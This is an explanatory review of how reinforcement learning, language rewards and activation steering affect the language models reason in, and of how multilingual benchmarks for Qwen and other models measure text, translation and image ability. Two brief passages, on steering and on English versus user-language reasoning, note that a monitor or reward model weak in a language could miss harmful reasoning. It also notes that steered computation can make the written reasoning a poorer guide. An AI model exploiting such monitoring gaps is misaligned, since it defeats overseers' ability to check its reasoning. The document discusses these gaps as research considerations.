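*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) uses the term "cross-lingual collapse" for a model's reasoning shifting away from the language of the problem during training. Its main experiments used GRPO to train small models on school mathematics problems translated into five languages. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy in Thai rose by 31.7 points, while the share of Thai words in its reasoning fell from 87% to 8%. In Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Ukrainian, the same model kept reasoning in the language of the problem and gained only 1.3 to 7.5 points.

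Meta's Llama 3.2 3B behaved differently. It switched to English when trained in Ukrainian, but when trained in Thai it gained 16.3 points with 84% of its words still in Thai. A model can therefore improve a lot without switching, and the training language alone isn't enough to predict whether a model will switch.

Harder problems make the model more likely to switch languages, because the gap between English and the other language matters more. After 2,000 training steps on Korean school problems, 94% of the words in Qwen2.5-1.5B's reasoning were Korean. When the training also included harder problems, the share was 14.5%. Accuracy on a more difficult test was also higher, at 46.7% compared with 27.1%, though some of that gain presumably came from practising on harder problems.

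### Paying for the right language

DeepSeek ran into language mixing with R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning without example answers. For R1, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, added a language-consistency reward:

reward for language = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

Reasoning with 90 Thai words out of 100 would earn 0.9, on top of the reward for the answer. DeepSeek reports a "slight degradation" in performance, which it accepted because people prefer reasoning they can read. In its test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the mathematics score held steady and the programming score fell slightly. The reward did not make R1 consistent in every language. DeepSeek optimised the model for Chinese and English, and warns that R1 may reason and answer in English when the question is in another language.

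A simpler version pays 1 for a correct answer and 0.2 for reasoning in Thai. With one answer of each kind, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.51:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, reasoned in Thai | 1.2 | +1.18 |
| Correct, reasoned in English | 1.0 | +0.78 |
| Wrong, reasoned in Thai | 0.2 | −0.78 |
| Wrong, reasoned in English | 0 | −1.18 |

The model learns mainly to answer correctly, and to prefer Thai when two answers are equally good. Training still makes a correct English answer more likely and a wrong Thai answer less likely.

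This bonus may be too small to stop the drift. In the example with eight answers, English reasoning earns 0.75 on average, while Thai earns 0.25 plus the bonus of 0.2, so training still favours English, though less strongly. To favour Thai, the bonus would have to exceed 0.5, the difference in success rates, so a model needs the largest bonus in the languages it reasons in worst. But a large bonus weakens the incentive to answer correctly. If correctness and language each earn 1, a wrong answer in Thai gets the same reward as a correct one in English.

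Even a small language bonus can distort training when every answer is wrong. If two wrong answers are in Thai and two in English, the rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of +1 and −1, as large as those that separate right answers from wrong ones. The model then learns to write in Thai but learns nothing about solving the problem. *GRPO Beyond English* avoids this by giving the language bonus only to correct answers and not dividing by the standard deviation.

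In the Ukrainian experiment with Llama, a language reward almost completely prevented the switch to English but reduced the gain in accuracy. Less random sampling also kept about 81% of the words in Ukrainian, but lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 65.6%.

### What reasoning in the user's language costs

Qi and colleagues began the model's reasoning for it with a sentence, in the user's language, promising to think in that language. On competition mathematics, this raised how often the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned in the user's language from 46% to 98%, but lowered its accuracy from 26% to 17%. On school mathematics, its accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%, so this model lost accuracy only on the harder problems. It had also had little training in reasoning in most of these languages.

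*GRPO Beyond English* tests what happens when a model gets that practice. The researchers trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: three pretrained Qwen3 models, their three post-trained counterparts, two Gemma 3 models and SmolLM3-3B. They trained each model separately in English, Chinese, German, French, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Thai, Swahili, Telugu and Bengali, and in another run on a mix of all 11. The training problems were 62 kinds of computer-generated puzzle, from arithmetic to mazes, which became harder as the model improved. A correct answer earned 1 point, plus 0.5 for the right format and 0.5 for reasoning in the chosen language, which was English in some runs and the language of the problem in others.

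The second kind of run works only if the model already reasons in the target language some of the time, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. The researchers required at least 2.5% of the initial reasoning to be in that language. The pretrained Qwen3 models met this condition in every language. Most of the post-trained models met it only in Chinese, though the 8-billion-parameter version also met it in German and Russian. Alibaba's post-training appears to have removed nearly all reasoning in languages such as French, Thai and Bengali.

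Rewarding English gave better results, but by only 1.3 to 4.1 points on average, depending on the model. The advantage was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, Chinese, Japanese or German. The table shows gains in points for the pretrained Qwen3-4B on tasks it had not trained on. The last two columns give the mean over all 11 languages.

| Language of the training problems | Same language, reasoning in it | Same language, reasoning in English | All languages, native reward | All languages, English reward |
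|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.9 | 33.0 | 27.7 | 30.2 |
| French | 31.6 | 33.2 | 28.5 | 30.3 |
| Russian | 31.6 | 33.6 | 28.1 | 30.8 |
| Thai | 31.1 | 32.9 | 27.5 | 31.0 |
| Bengali | 31.8 | 33.6 | 26.0 | 30.1 |
| Swahili | 13.7 | 15.3 | 24.1 | 29.4 |

The gains are so large partly because a pretrained model has not yet learned to answer questions in the expected form. Reasoning in English adds only about two points within the training language, but it matters more for the other languages. After Swahili training, for example, the average gain is 5.3 points higher with English reasoning. One likely reason is that models trained to reason in one language sometimes keep using it when the question is in another. Across all such models, about half of the reasoning on unfamiliar languages was in the training language.

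Much of the improvement from training in one language carried over to others. Averaged over the nine models with English reasoning, training on Spanish problems raised scores on familiar puzzles in French by 24.6 points, nearly as much as the 25.6 from French training. For two of the Qwen models, training in Bengali improved Chinese scores more than training in any other foreign language, including English. Swahili benefited least from training in other languages. Its score rose by 32.2 points with Swahili training, compared with 20.5 with Telugu, the next best, and 17.3 with English. The mixed run raised Swahili by 20.7 points and Korean by 26.6, although it included no Korean problems.

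The averages hide some serious losses. The post-trained Qwen3-4B lost 15.7 points on hard mathematics in the language it trained on and 20.7 in the others, even with English reasoning. Training on English problems avoided most of the loss. Post-trained Qwen3 models that trained on Swahili or Telugu also became much worse at tasks containing English text. The researchers ran each experiment once, with the same settings, so better tuning might prevent some of these losses. Still, a developer who adds reasoning in Swahili to a finished Qwen model should retest it on English and hard mathematics.

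### Choosing a language for each problem

English isn't the best choice for every question. With Qwen3-4B, reasoning in another language solves 3–9% of school mathematics problems that English reasoning gets wrong, according to Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *x1*. They trained models to pick the better language for each problem, in two steps:

1. The model translated its own reasoning on 200 questions into 30 languages and trained on the results, which taught it to reason in any language on request.
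2. It then answered mathematics and culture questions twice, reasoning once in English and once in another language. The researchers kept the better answer, dropped ties, and trained the original model on the reasoning that had won.

All the reasoning came from the model itself or its multilingual copy, so a stronger teacher can't explain the improvement. The gains over the original Qwen3 models, in points, were modest:

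| Test | 4B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| MT-AIME (competition mathematics) | 1.1 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| FORK (food customs) | 4.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| CulturalBench (cultural knowledge) | 1.9 | 3.3 | 0.7 |

Ye and colleagues argue that larger models still benefit from thinking about a culture in its own language. When they looked only at questions where the model changed language, the benefit stayed about the same from 4 to 32 billion parameters on culture questions but shrank on school mathematics. The model also recalled fewer cultural facts per answer, but their accuracy rose, from 47.7% to 53.4% in the 4-billion-parameter version.

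The overall scores support a weaker conclusion. The largest model gained only 0.7 points on each culture test, and on CulturalBench it gained 1.7 with thinking turned off, so some of the improvement came from the extra training rather than the choice of language. Both culture tests are also written in English, so they measure whether thinking in Korean helps with English questions about Korea. The results might differ for questions that Korean users ask in Korean.

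### Mixing languages on purpose

Mixed-language reasoning can be useful, although DeepSeek treated it as a fault. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B write most of its reasoning in English but leave names, quotations and key terms in Korean. They kept only examples in which 5–20% of the characters were Korean, then trained smaller models on them. The table compares mixed-language with single-language reasoning for Google's Gemma 3 4B and the Korean model Kanana 1.5 8B.

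| Language of reasoning | Gemma, Korean culture and language | Gemma, mathematics | Kanana, Korean culture and language | Kanana, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.3 | 48.1 | 66.2 | 60.5 |
| Korean | 40.6 | 25.6 | 67.2 | 31.8 |
| Mixed | 54.9 | 55.8 | 74.6 | 57.4 |

Son and colleagues found that a model reasoning in English often mistranslates the Korean question, then drifts further from it as the reasoning gets longer. Keeping the important words in Korean helps prevent this. The gain of more than eight points over English on Kanana's culture test is large enough to take seriously, although each figure comes from a single run. The poor mathematics scores for Korean reasoning are less conclusive, because they may partly reflect how well Qwen3-32B, which wrote the examples, reasons in Korean.

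### Steering the model while it runs

A developer can also change a model's internal vectors without training it. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Multilingual Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs and LVLMs via Representation Engineering*, compared those vectors when a model solved the same 100 problems in English and in another language, such as Thai. The average difference gives a direction from Thai towards English. As the model answers a new Thai question, software adds a multiple of it in a middle layer:

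new vector = old vector + α × (average English vector − average Thai vector)

The software then rescales the result to its original length. The number α sets the strength of the push. The push alone tends to make the model answer in English, so in a later layer the software adds a second vector that points back towards Thai. This second vector comes from the difference between an instruction to answer in Thai and the same instruction for English.

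Across six models, three of them with vision, steering raised accuracy outside English by an average of 5.48 points, and by 7.54 in Thai and Swahili. The share of responses in the right language rose by 3.78 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 34.9 to 44.5 on MMathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, and from 52.0 to 57.1 on MMathVista. MMathVista is the fairer test because Li and colleagues built the vectors for vision models from MathVerse problems. Prompting the model to reason step by step in several languages already reached 41.8 on MMathVerse and 56.2 on MMathVista, so steering improved much less on the best prompt than on the plain model.

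Steering requires access to the model's internals, which open weights provide and a hosted service usually doesn't. It also complicates oversight, because it pushes the model's computation towards English while the written reasoning stays in Thai. The text may therefore be a poorer guide to how the model reached its answer.

### English for accuracy or the user's language for checking

The case for reasoning in English is strongest for hard mathematics and other problems where anyone can check the final answer. English usually takes fewer tokens, and many developers and automated monitors work best in it. This also matters for safety training, because the safety reward model that Guo and colleagues used for R1 scored the reasoning along with the answer. A reward model that is weak in Thai could miss a harmful plan written in Thai.

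Reasoning in the user's language makes more sense when an answer depends on local knowledge or on the exact wording of the question, as legal and medical questions often do. A reader can then see whether the model understood the question. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* suggests that the model reason internally and give the user a summary in their language. That would take less computation than translating everything, but a summary can leave out the step where the reasoning went wrong.

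The nine-point loss that Qi and colleagues measured overstates how much accuracy a model has to lose when it reasons in the user's language. They forced the language on a model with little practice in it, while *GRPO Beyond English* found much smaller gaps after training. For French or German, a developer can probably give up a point or two for reasoning that users can read. Swahili is a harder case because models reason worse in it, so Swahili speakers would have more mistakes to catch, and it is unknown how many they would catch. Qi and colleagues argue that readable reasoning helps users oversee a model, but they measured only the language of the reasoning and the accuracy of the answers.

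## Measuring text ability outside English

Benchmark scores are the main public evidence that a model can use a language it is listed as supporting. The usual summary is the language gap, the English score minus the score in another language on the same questions. A small gap may mean that the model knows the language well, but it may also mean that the test required little knowledge of the language or had too few questions to reveal a difference.

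### What Alibaba tests

Alibaba lists 119 languages and dialects for Qwen3. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives multilingual results for the post-trained models on seven tests:

| Test | Content | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Belebele | reading comprehension | 80 |
| MT-AIME2024 | competition mathematics, translated | 55 |
| INCLUDE | exam questions from many countries | 44 |
| PolyMath | mathematics | 18 |
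| MMMLU | general knowledge, translated from English | 14 |
| MLogiQA | logical reasoning | 10 |
| Multi-IF | following instructions over several turns | 8 |

Belebele covers 122 language varieties, but the Qwen team left out 42 that it calls "unoptimized". It dropped Yoruba from MMMLU for the same reason. Skipping languages that Qwen3 was never meant to support is reasonable, but the resulting averages can't be compared with those of a lab that included them. Qwen3-32B averages about 88 on Belebele in thinking mode, with each of the 80 remaining languages weighted equally. If it scored 50 in the other 42, its average over all 122 would be about 75.

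The seven tests also leave large areas untested. The only sub-Saharan African languages in any of them are Afrikaans, Somali, Swahili and Cape Verdean Creole, so Hausa and Amharic are missing.

The team publishes separate scores for only 12 languages, all widely spoken: Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian, Arabic, Japanese, Korean, Indonesian, Russian, Vietnamese, German and Thai. It reports Belebele by language family, which hides differences between individual languages. Qwen3-32B's Indo-European score of 90.7 averages 40 languages, ranging from English and German to Sindhi and Assamese. A score of 60 in Assamese would lower that average by less than a point.

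None of the seven tests measures how well the model writes. Yet writing tasks made up 30–45% of user requests in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, a study led by Alibaba's international commerce division, while mathematics made up 3–7%. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) based these figures on 10,000 requests in each of six languages. They also surveyed 2,024 papers with multilingual benchmarks from 2021 to 2024. Two thirds covered only tasks such as classification and multiple choice, and under a quarter covered only tasks where the model has to produce text.

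Qwen lists 201 languages for Qwen3.5 and reports results on eight multilingual tests, each as a single average. Its page gives the number of languages for only two of them, 29 for the knowledge exam MMLU-ProX and 55 for the translation test WMT24++. A third, the instruction test MAXIFE, is scored in 23 settings including English. Global PIQA, a commonsense test built for more than 100 languages, may cover the most languages of the eight, but the page does not state how many Qwen used.

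Comparing MMLU-ProX with its English original, MMLU-Pro, gives a rough language gap:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-ProX | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 84.4 | 77.9 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 86.7 | 82.2 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 86.1 | 82.2 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.7 | 78.5 | 5.2 |

The gap shrank by about a third between the two Qwen generations, mostly because the multilingual score rose. This is good evidence of progress in the languages that MMLU-ProX covers, but no evidence about the other 170 or so on Qwen3.5's list. Qwen4's launch comparison provides even less evidence because it has no category for languages.

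### What a 10% sample can show

To save time, the Qwen team tested Qwen3 on 10% of the questions in INCLUDE and MMMLU. The published Korean scores on INCLUDE are all multiples of 2 points, which is consistent with about 50 questions. The German scores move in steps of 7.1 points, which implies about 14.

If a model answers a share p of n randomly chosen questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

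1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a score of 75%, this gives:

| Questions | Margin, in points |
|---|---|
| 14 | ±23 |
| 50 | ±12 |
| 500 | ±4 |
| 1,400 | ±2 |

A Korean score of 75 could therefore come from a model that would score anywhere from the low 60s to the high 80s on the full test. The German results are misleading for ranking models. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in its family, scores 57.1 in thinking mode with eight questions right, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 50.0 with seven.

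MMMLU is affected much less because it has about 14,000 questions per language, so a tenth of them is still 1,400. The INCLUDE average over 44 languages is also fairly reliable, with a margin of error of around 2 points if most languages kept about 50 questions. Differences between two models are a little more precise than this formula suggests, because both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong.

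MT-AIME2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The English scores average 64 attempts, but the scores in other languages are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a single attempt. In Arabic, Qwen3-32B beats the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B by 86.7 to 76.7, a difference of three problems. Averaging over 55 languages smooths out luck in the attempts, but the problems are the same 30 in translation, so a model that happens to be good at them will look good in every language.

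### Instructions that do not survive translation

IFEval tests whether models follow English instructions that a program can check, such as writing a set number of paragraphs or avoiding a certain word. *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to 14 South Asian languages and gives a useful list of the problems that arise in doing so.

Some English prompts require an answer in capital letters. Devanagari and the other Indian scripts have no capitals, so an answer written in them can't meet this requirement. An English prompt implies that the answer should be in English, but its Hindi translation does not, so the researchers added "Respond in English" to such prompts before translating them.

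Another kind of prompt requires an answer in German that avoids the word "Flughafen" (airport). If the translation system translates "Flughafen" into Hindi with the rest of the prompt, any German answer will pass, even one that contains "Flughafen". The system also sometimes followed a prompt instead of translating it. For example, it responded to an English request to summarise a text with a summary in the target language.

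Even a perfectly translated test needs scoring software that suits the language. A program that looks for full stops will miscount Hindi sentences, which traditionally end in a vertical bar. Jayakumar and colleagues replaced the original code for counting sentences and words with a library made for Indian languages.

These errors can be large. Jayakumar and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in 30 languages, Marco-Bench-MIF, which found that machine-translated instructions underestimated accuracy by 7–22% compared with versions adapted to each language. They also criticise MAXIFE, one of the tests Alibaba uses for Qwen3.5, for translating without such adaptation. Such translation errors make a model look worse than it is, so they may account for part of a measured gap between languages.

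### Fourteen Indian languages

After corrections, 490 of the 541 IFEval prompts remained. One native speaker per language then checked them, and 321 passed this check in every language. Because every language uses the same prompts, a model's scores can be compared across languages. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which each model followed every instruction.

| Model | English | Hindi | Average of 14 | Lowest |
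|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.4 | 30.5 | 25.8 | 21.5 (Tamil) |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.0 | 66.4 | 54.3 | 46.7 (Punjabi) |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 74.1 | 62.7 | 52.6 (Odia) |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.2 | 78.5 | 72.8 | 64.8 (Sanskrit) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2 | 85.0 | 76.1 | 64.8 (Sanskrit) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6 | 79.4 | 72.0 | 63.5 (Odia) |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 88.9 | 80.4 (Sanskrit) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 86.0 (Odia) |

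Increasing Qwen3's size from 4 to 32 billion parameters raises its score by only 2 points in English but by more than 18 in the Indian languages. A developer who picks a small model because it does as well as a large one in English could therefore get much worse results in Punjabi. The margin of error for one language is about 5 points, so the small differences between Qwen3-32B, Llama and Gemma mean little, but the gap between Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 is real.

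Thinking mode raised Qwen3's scores by roughly 5 to 8 points and narrowed the gap with English at every size except the smallest, where it made almost no difference. Jayakumar and colleagues tested thinking mode only on Qwen3.

Formatting instructions were easy for all the models. They were good at avoiding a forbidden word but much worse at including a required one, which requires producing the word's exact form. They also had trouble when a prompt in an Indian language asked for an answer in English. Some models answered in the language of the prompt, and others switched to English but didn't use the required capitals. Even in Hindi, success on this kind of task was 28 points lower than with English prompts.

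The researchers made a second test from Indian material. They took passages from a collection of Indian texts, picked out keywords that occur naturally in them, and had Gemini 2.5 write a prompt around each passage. Native speakers checked these too. The ranking changed a great deal:

| Model | Translated prompts | Prompts from Indian texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.0 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5 | 88.9 | 75.9 |
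| Gemma 3 27B | 76.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.1 | 70.0 |

The two tests probably measure different skills, so neither is enough by itself to measure ability in Indian languages. Qwen3-14B moved ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on the second test, but this doesn't establish that translated tests favor Western models. The second test also uses only six kinds of instruction, chosen because they translate badly, and most concern keywords or counting. Llama 3.2 1B's score rose from 18.3 to 52.7, which is hard to explain by better knowledge of India.

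### Questions about someone else's country

Even a flawlessly translated test can contain the wrong questions for speakers of the new language. MKQA, a widely used test, consists of questions that people typed into Google in English, translated into other languages. Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know About My Nation?*, found questions in it about the American television series *Modern Family* and *Rick and Morty* but none about Bollywood. A low score in Hindi on such a test partly reflects how much people have written online in Hindi about American television.

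Tanwar and colleagues built a test with separate questions for Japan, India, China, Germany, Spain, Russia, Mexico, the United States and the United Kingdom. The questions ask where a monument or national park is, when a leader was born or when a war began. Each question has four possible answers and is written in four ways in each of seven languages. The test covers 1,760 monuments, parks, leaders and wars, for a total of 49,280 questions.

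In the main results, which are for older models, GPT-4 and the others mostly did best in English or another Western language, even on questions about India, China or Japan. But they often scored higher on questions about those three countries than on questions about Germany or Spain. A model can evidently store facts about a country and be unable to produce them in that country's language.

The researchers measured this with a ratio they call total coverage:

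facts known in all seven languages / facts known in at least one

A model gets credit for a fact in a language if it correctly answers at least three of the four wordings of the question. If it gets credit for 100 monuments in at least one language and for 60 of them in all seven, the ratio is 60%. GPT-4 reached 63% for monuments and 28% for leaders' birth years, while Meta's Llama 3 8B reached 14% and 10%.

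Qwen3 appears in an appendix. These are the scores of Qwen3-14B, in percent:

| Topic | English | Spanish | Hindi | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 57.9 | 77.1 | 53.7 | 29.9 | 42.6 |
| Leaders | 63.8 | 59.1 | 31.7 | 3.8 | 11.7 |
| Wars | 67.9 | 63.7 | 49.0 | 48.1 | 41.6 |
| National parks | 72.0 | 77.5 | 44.8 | 21.7 | 30.5 |

Alibaba's Qwen3 scores far lower in Chinese than in Spanish, but its 3.8% in Chinese is too low to be explained by a lack of knowledge, since guessing would score about 25%. The most likely explanation is that Qwen3 often gave its answer in a form that the scoring program did not recognise, such as a year written differently from the option. The smaller Qwen3-8B also scores below chance in English, with 12% on questions about leaders compared with 48% in Spanish. These figures can't support any conclusion about what Qwen3 knows in Chinese.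 They also can't show whether a Chinese model knows more about China than an American one does, because Tanwar and colleagues don't break them down by country.

### Do better scores mean happier users?

One way to judge a benchmark is to check whether it ranks models as users do. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where people see two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for the better one. Researchers compare its ranking with a benchmark's using Spearman's correlation,

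ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

Wu and colleagues compared benchmark scores with local judgements of 30 models. In Chinese, scores on CMMLU, which uses questions from real Chinese exams, had a correlation of 0.68 with those judgements. Scores on a machine-translated version of the English exam MMLU had a correlation of 0.47. They conclude that native benchmarks match local judgement better than translated ones.

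I would be hard to argue that this is wrong, but the evidence is one test in one language.

With 30 models, the 95% range around 0.68 is roughly 0.4 to 0.8, which overlaps widely with the range around 0.47. CMMLU also differs from MMLU in subject matter and difficulty, so its origin may not fully explain its better fit.

Better translation made little difference. The human-translated Global-MMLU correlated with user votes at 0.49 in Chinese, and in all five languages tested its correlation was only 0.004 to 0.028 higher than that of the machine-translated version. A more natural reading is that better translation does not help much when the questions have little to do with what users ask, although Wu and colleagues take the result as a sign that high-quality translation matters.

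The results for MGSM, a set of translated school mathematics problems, seem to contradict this. Its correlations, from 0.71 to 0.86, were among the highest in the study. But Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found correlations of −0.09 for MT-AIME2024, a set of translated competition problems, and −0.26 for INCLUDE.

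The two studies compared different models. Wu and colleagues included strong and weak ones, and a strong model tends to be better at both mathematics and conversation. Skorobogat and colleagues compared only large models of similar strength: Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each with and without thinking. Thinking greatly improves mathematics scores but often did not improve user votes. A translated maths test can therefore help to tell good models from poor ones, but it is little help in choosing between two good ones. Six models are also too few to distinguish a correlation of −0.26 from zero.

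Among those six models, MT-AIME2024 scores correlated strongly with scores on an English mathematics competition (0.94), and INCLUDE scores with those on an English knowledge exam (0.83). Skorobogat and colleagues also manually reviewed Qwen3-235B's mistakes in 11 languages. In French, Russian and Thai, every mathematics error came from faulty reasoning rather than misunderstanding the question. On INCLUDE, over 96% of the errors in Bengali and Chinese came from missing facts.

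They argue that such tests do not measure language ability. That is fair for the mathematics, but if a model does not know a fact about Bengal, that is still a problem for Bengali users. It calls for a different remedy, such as more text about Bengal, not all of which has to be in Bengali.

Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, makes translated tests even less reliable. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that its effect carries over between languages, so a model that saw a question and its answer in English may do better on the Thai translation. The problems in MT-AIME2024 had been public for over a year when Alibaba released Qwen3. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 85.7 on the English 2024 competition and 81.5 on the 2025 one, a difference of about one question, so there is no sign of a large effect. Still, a memorised answer would raise the score in every language the model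 can read and make the gap between languages look smaller than it is.

### Grading text in a language the grader barely knows

Tests of writing avoid some of these problems, but the answers have to be graded. For WMT24++, Alibaba used XCOMET-XXL, a neural network that predicts how human raters would score a translation. It was trained on human ratings, which are plentiful for German and Chinese but scarce for most small languages. In languages with few ratings, it may give high scores to fluent text that gets the meaning wrong, and an average over 55 languages does not show where that happens.

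A general language model used as the judge has the same weakness. Wu and colleagues warn that its own imbalance between languages may carry over into its judgments. Fu and Liu found low agreement between verdicts in different languages, which suggests that it does.

Skorobogat and colleagues avoid this problem with round-trip translation. The model under test translates an English text into another language and back, and a judge compares the two English versions. The judge doesn't need to know the other language, such as Hausa, to notice that half a paragraph is missing, and no one has to write a reference translation.

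The Lost in Translation benchmark has 200 texts, including academic abstracts, slang and passages that depend on politeness or implied meaning. Each text is translated through eight chains of four languages. The African chain, for example, runs from English through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic and back to English. The judge, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, takes off 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as invented content. A text passes if it scores 80 or more. If the score starts at 100, a text can pass with up to four major errors but not with a critical one.

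For a simpler version of the test in seven large languages, the ranking of the six models had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from user votes, which means the two differed only in the order of two adjacent models. However, the sample is small, and the models are strong in all seven languages. No comparable user votes confirm the scores for Hausa or Quechua.

Translating a text into another language and back into English can hide errors. If a model translates the "bank" of a river with the Hausa word for a financial bank, then translates that word back as "bank", the English is perfect even though the Hausa is wrong. The return translation can also remove stiff or impolite wording. To test for this, Skorobogat and colleagues wrote 60 extra texts full of idioms, double meanings and confusing syntax. The models ranked much as before, which shows that the ranking is stable, but native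 speakers would have to read the Hausa to tell whether it was right.

A chain's pass rate also makes each translation look worse than it is. Each chain has five translations, so if every step kept 90% of the texts intact, only 59% would be intact at the end. The pass rate is best used to compare models.

### Where the gap has closed and where it has not

This table gives the percentage of texts that passed. The first column averages the East Asian, Central European and Near Eastern chains, and the second averages the Southeast Asian, South Asian and North European ones. All the models except Gemini and Gemma are Chinese, and where a Chinese lab offers both thinking and non-thinking versions, the table shows the thinking one.

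| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | African chain | South American chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 78.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0 | 81.3 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 89.5 | 82.0 | 41.0 | 15.0 |
| GLM-5 | 89.8 | 80.0 | 30.5 | 7.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 84.0 | 65.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 76.3 | 56.0 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.0 | 61.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
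| MiniMax-M2.5 | 64.7 | 34.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The best Chinese models now lose little when translating widely spoken languages such as Japanese, German and Turkish. They do nearly as well in Southeast Asian languages. On the translation chain through Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Tagalog, GLM-5 had a pass rate of 86.5% and Qwen3.5 had 82%, though Gemini and Gemma both had rates above 92%. On the South Asian chain of Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Punjabi, Qwen3.5 reached 77% and Gemma 90%.

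The African results show the biggest change between generations. Qwen3-235B passed 1 of 200 texts and Qwen3.5-397B passed 82. Qwen 3.5 4B also started far ahead of Qwen 3 4B in Yu and colleagues' tests on 20 African languages. Even so, the African chain badly damaged most texts, and Gemma did much better with a fraction of the parameters. Apart from Zhipu with GLM-5, the other Chinese labs had made barely any progress. The South American chain alternates Portuguese and Spanish, which the models handle well, with Quechua and Guarani, so the failures there almost certainly come from the two indigenous languages.

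Model rankings vary by language group. Gemma beat Qwen3.5 by 19 points on the African chain but trailed it by more than 25 on the North European chain, which includes Icelandic and Lithuanian. A developer can't tell from a model's average score which of two small languages it handles better.

Casual language is a weak point even for strong models. Across all eight chains, Qwen3.5 passed 81% of the texts that test basic meaning but only 45% of the informal ones, compared with 80% for Gemini. Thinking had mixed effects on informal translation, lowering DeepSeek's score by about 9 points and raising GLM-5's by 13, although Skorobogat and colleagues, who report these figures, write that it consistently hurts. In the low-resource chains, thinking helped all the large Chinese models, raising Qwen3.5's score from 18% to 28%.

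The reading comprehension scores in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* look much more even. On Belebele, Qwen3-32B scored 84.5 in the Dravidian languages of southern India and 86.7 in the Austronesian family, which includes Indonesian and Tagalog. Qwen2.5-32B had scored 67.8 and 70.6. Indo-European languages' lead over Dravidian ones fell from almost 18 points to 6. Choosing the right answer about a short passage requires much less knowledge of a language than writing in it, so a model's reading can catch up long before its writing.

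All these results describe models that their makers have since replaced. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba each released at least one newer generation or version in 2026, and the jump from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 shows how quickly a score can go out of date. For a particular language, regional test suites such as AfroBench for Africa and SEA-HELM for Southeast Asia are more useful than a global average because they report each language separately. If a model fails on a chain that passes through Swahili, Hausa and Amharic, for example, a clinic in Kano can't tell from the result whether it failed at the Hausa step.

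## Measuring image, document and speech ability outside English

A wrong answer about a picture can have more causes than a wrong answer about a text. Suppose a driver photographs a street in Bangkok and asks a model in Hausa whether she may park there, and the model wrongly says yes. It may have overlooked the no-parking sign, misread the Thai on it, or misunderstood the question. It may also not know that red and white stripes on a Thai kerb forbid parking. These faults need different remedies, but an accuracy score doesn't show which one occurred.

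### Changing one language at a time

Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing the language of the picture and the language of the question separately. *MInfoVisQA* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with 128 questions about charts and tables. Software redrew each chart or table in 24 languages with the same numbers. The models answered with the picture and question in the same language, and then with the question in English or Chinese and the picture in another language. That makes 24 + 23 + 23 = 70 versions of each question, or 8,960 in total.

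In one example, the correct answer to an English question is "Winter". OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna gets it right with the English chart but answers "Autumn" with the Japanese one. The question and the numbers haven't changed, and the answer requires no knowledge of Japan, so the labels are the likely problem. A few more tests would show what went wrong:

1. Repeat the question several times. The models ran with some randomness, so one wrong answer could be bad luck.
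2. Add a correct transcription of the Japanese labels. If the model now answers "Winter", it had misread the script.
3. If it is still wrong, ask in plain text what the Japanese words for the seasons mean. If the model knows them, it probably matched the labels to the wrong parts of the chart.
4. Ask the question in Japanese about the English chart, to see whether the language of the question causes trouble too.

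*Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (2026) describes a version of the second test that takes fewer resources to run. In this version, the model has to write out the text in the image before choosing an answer.

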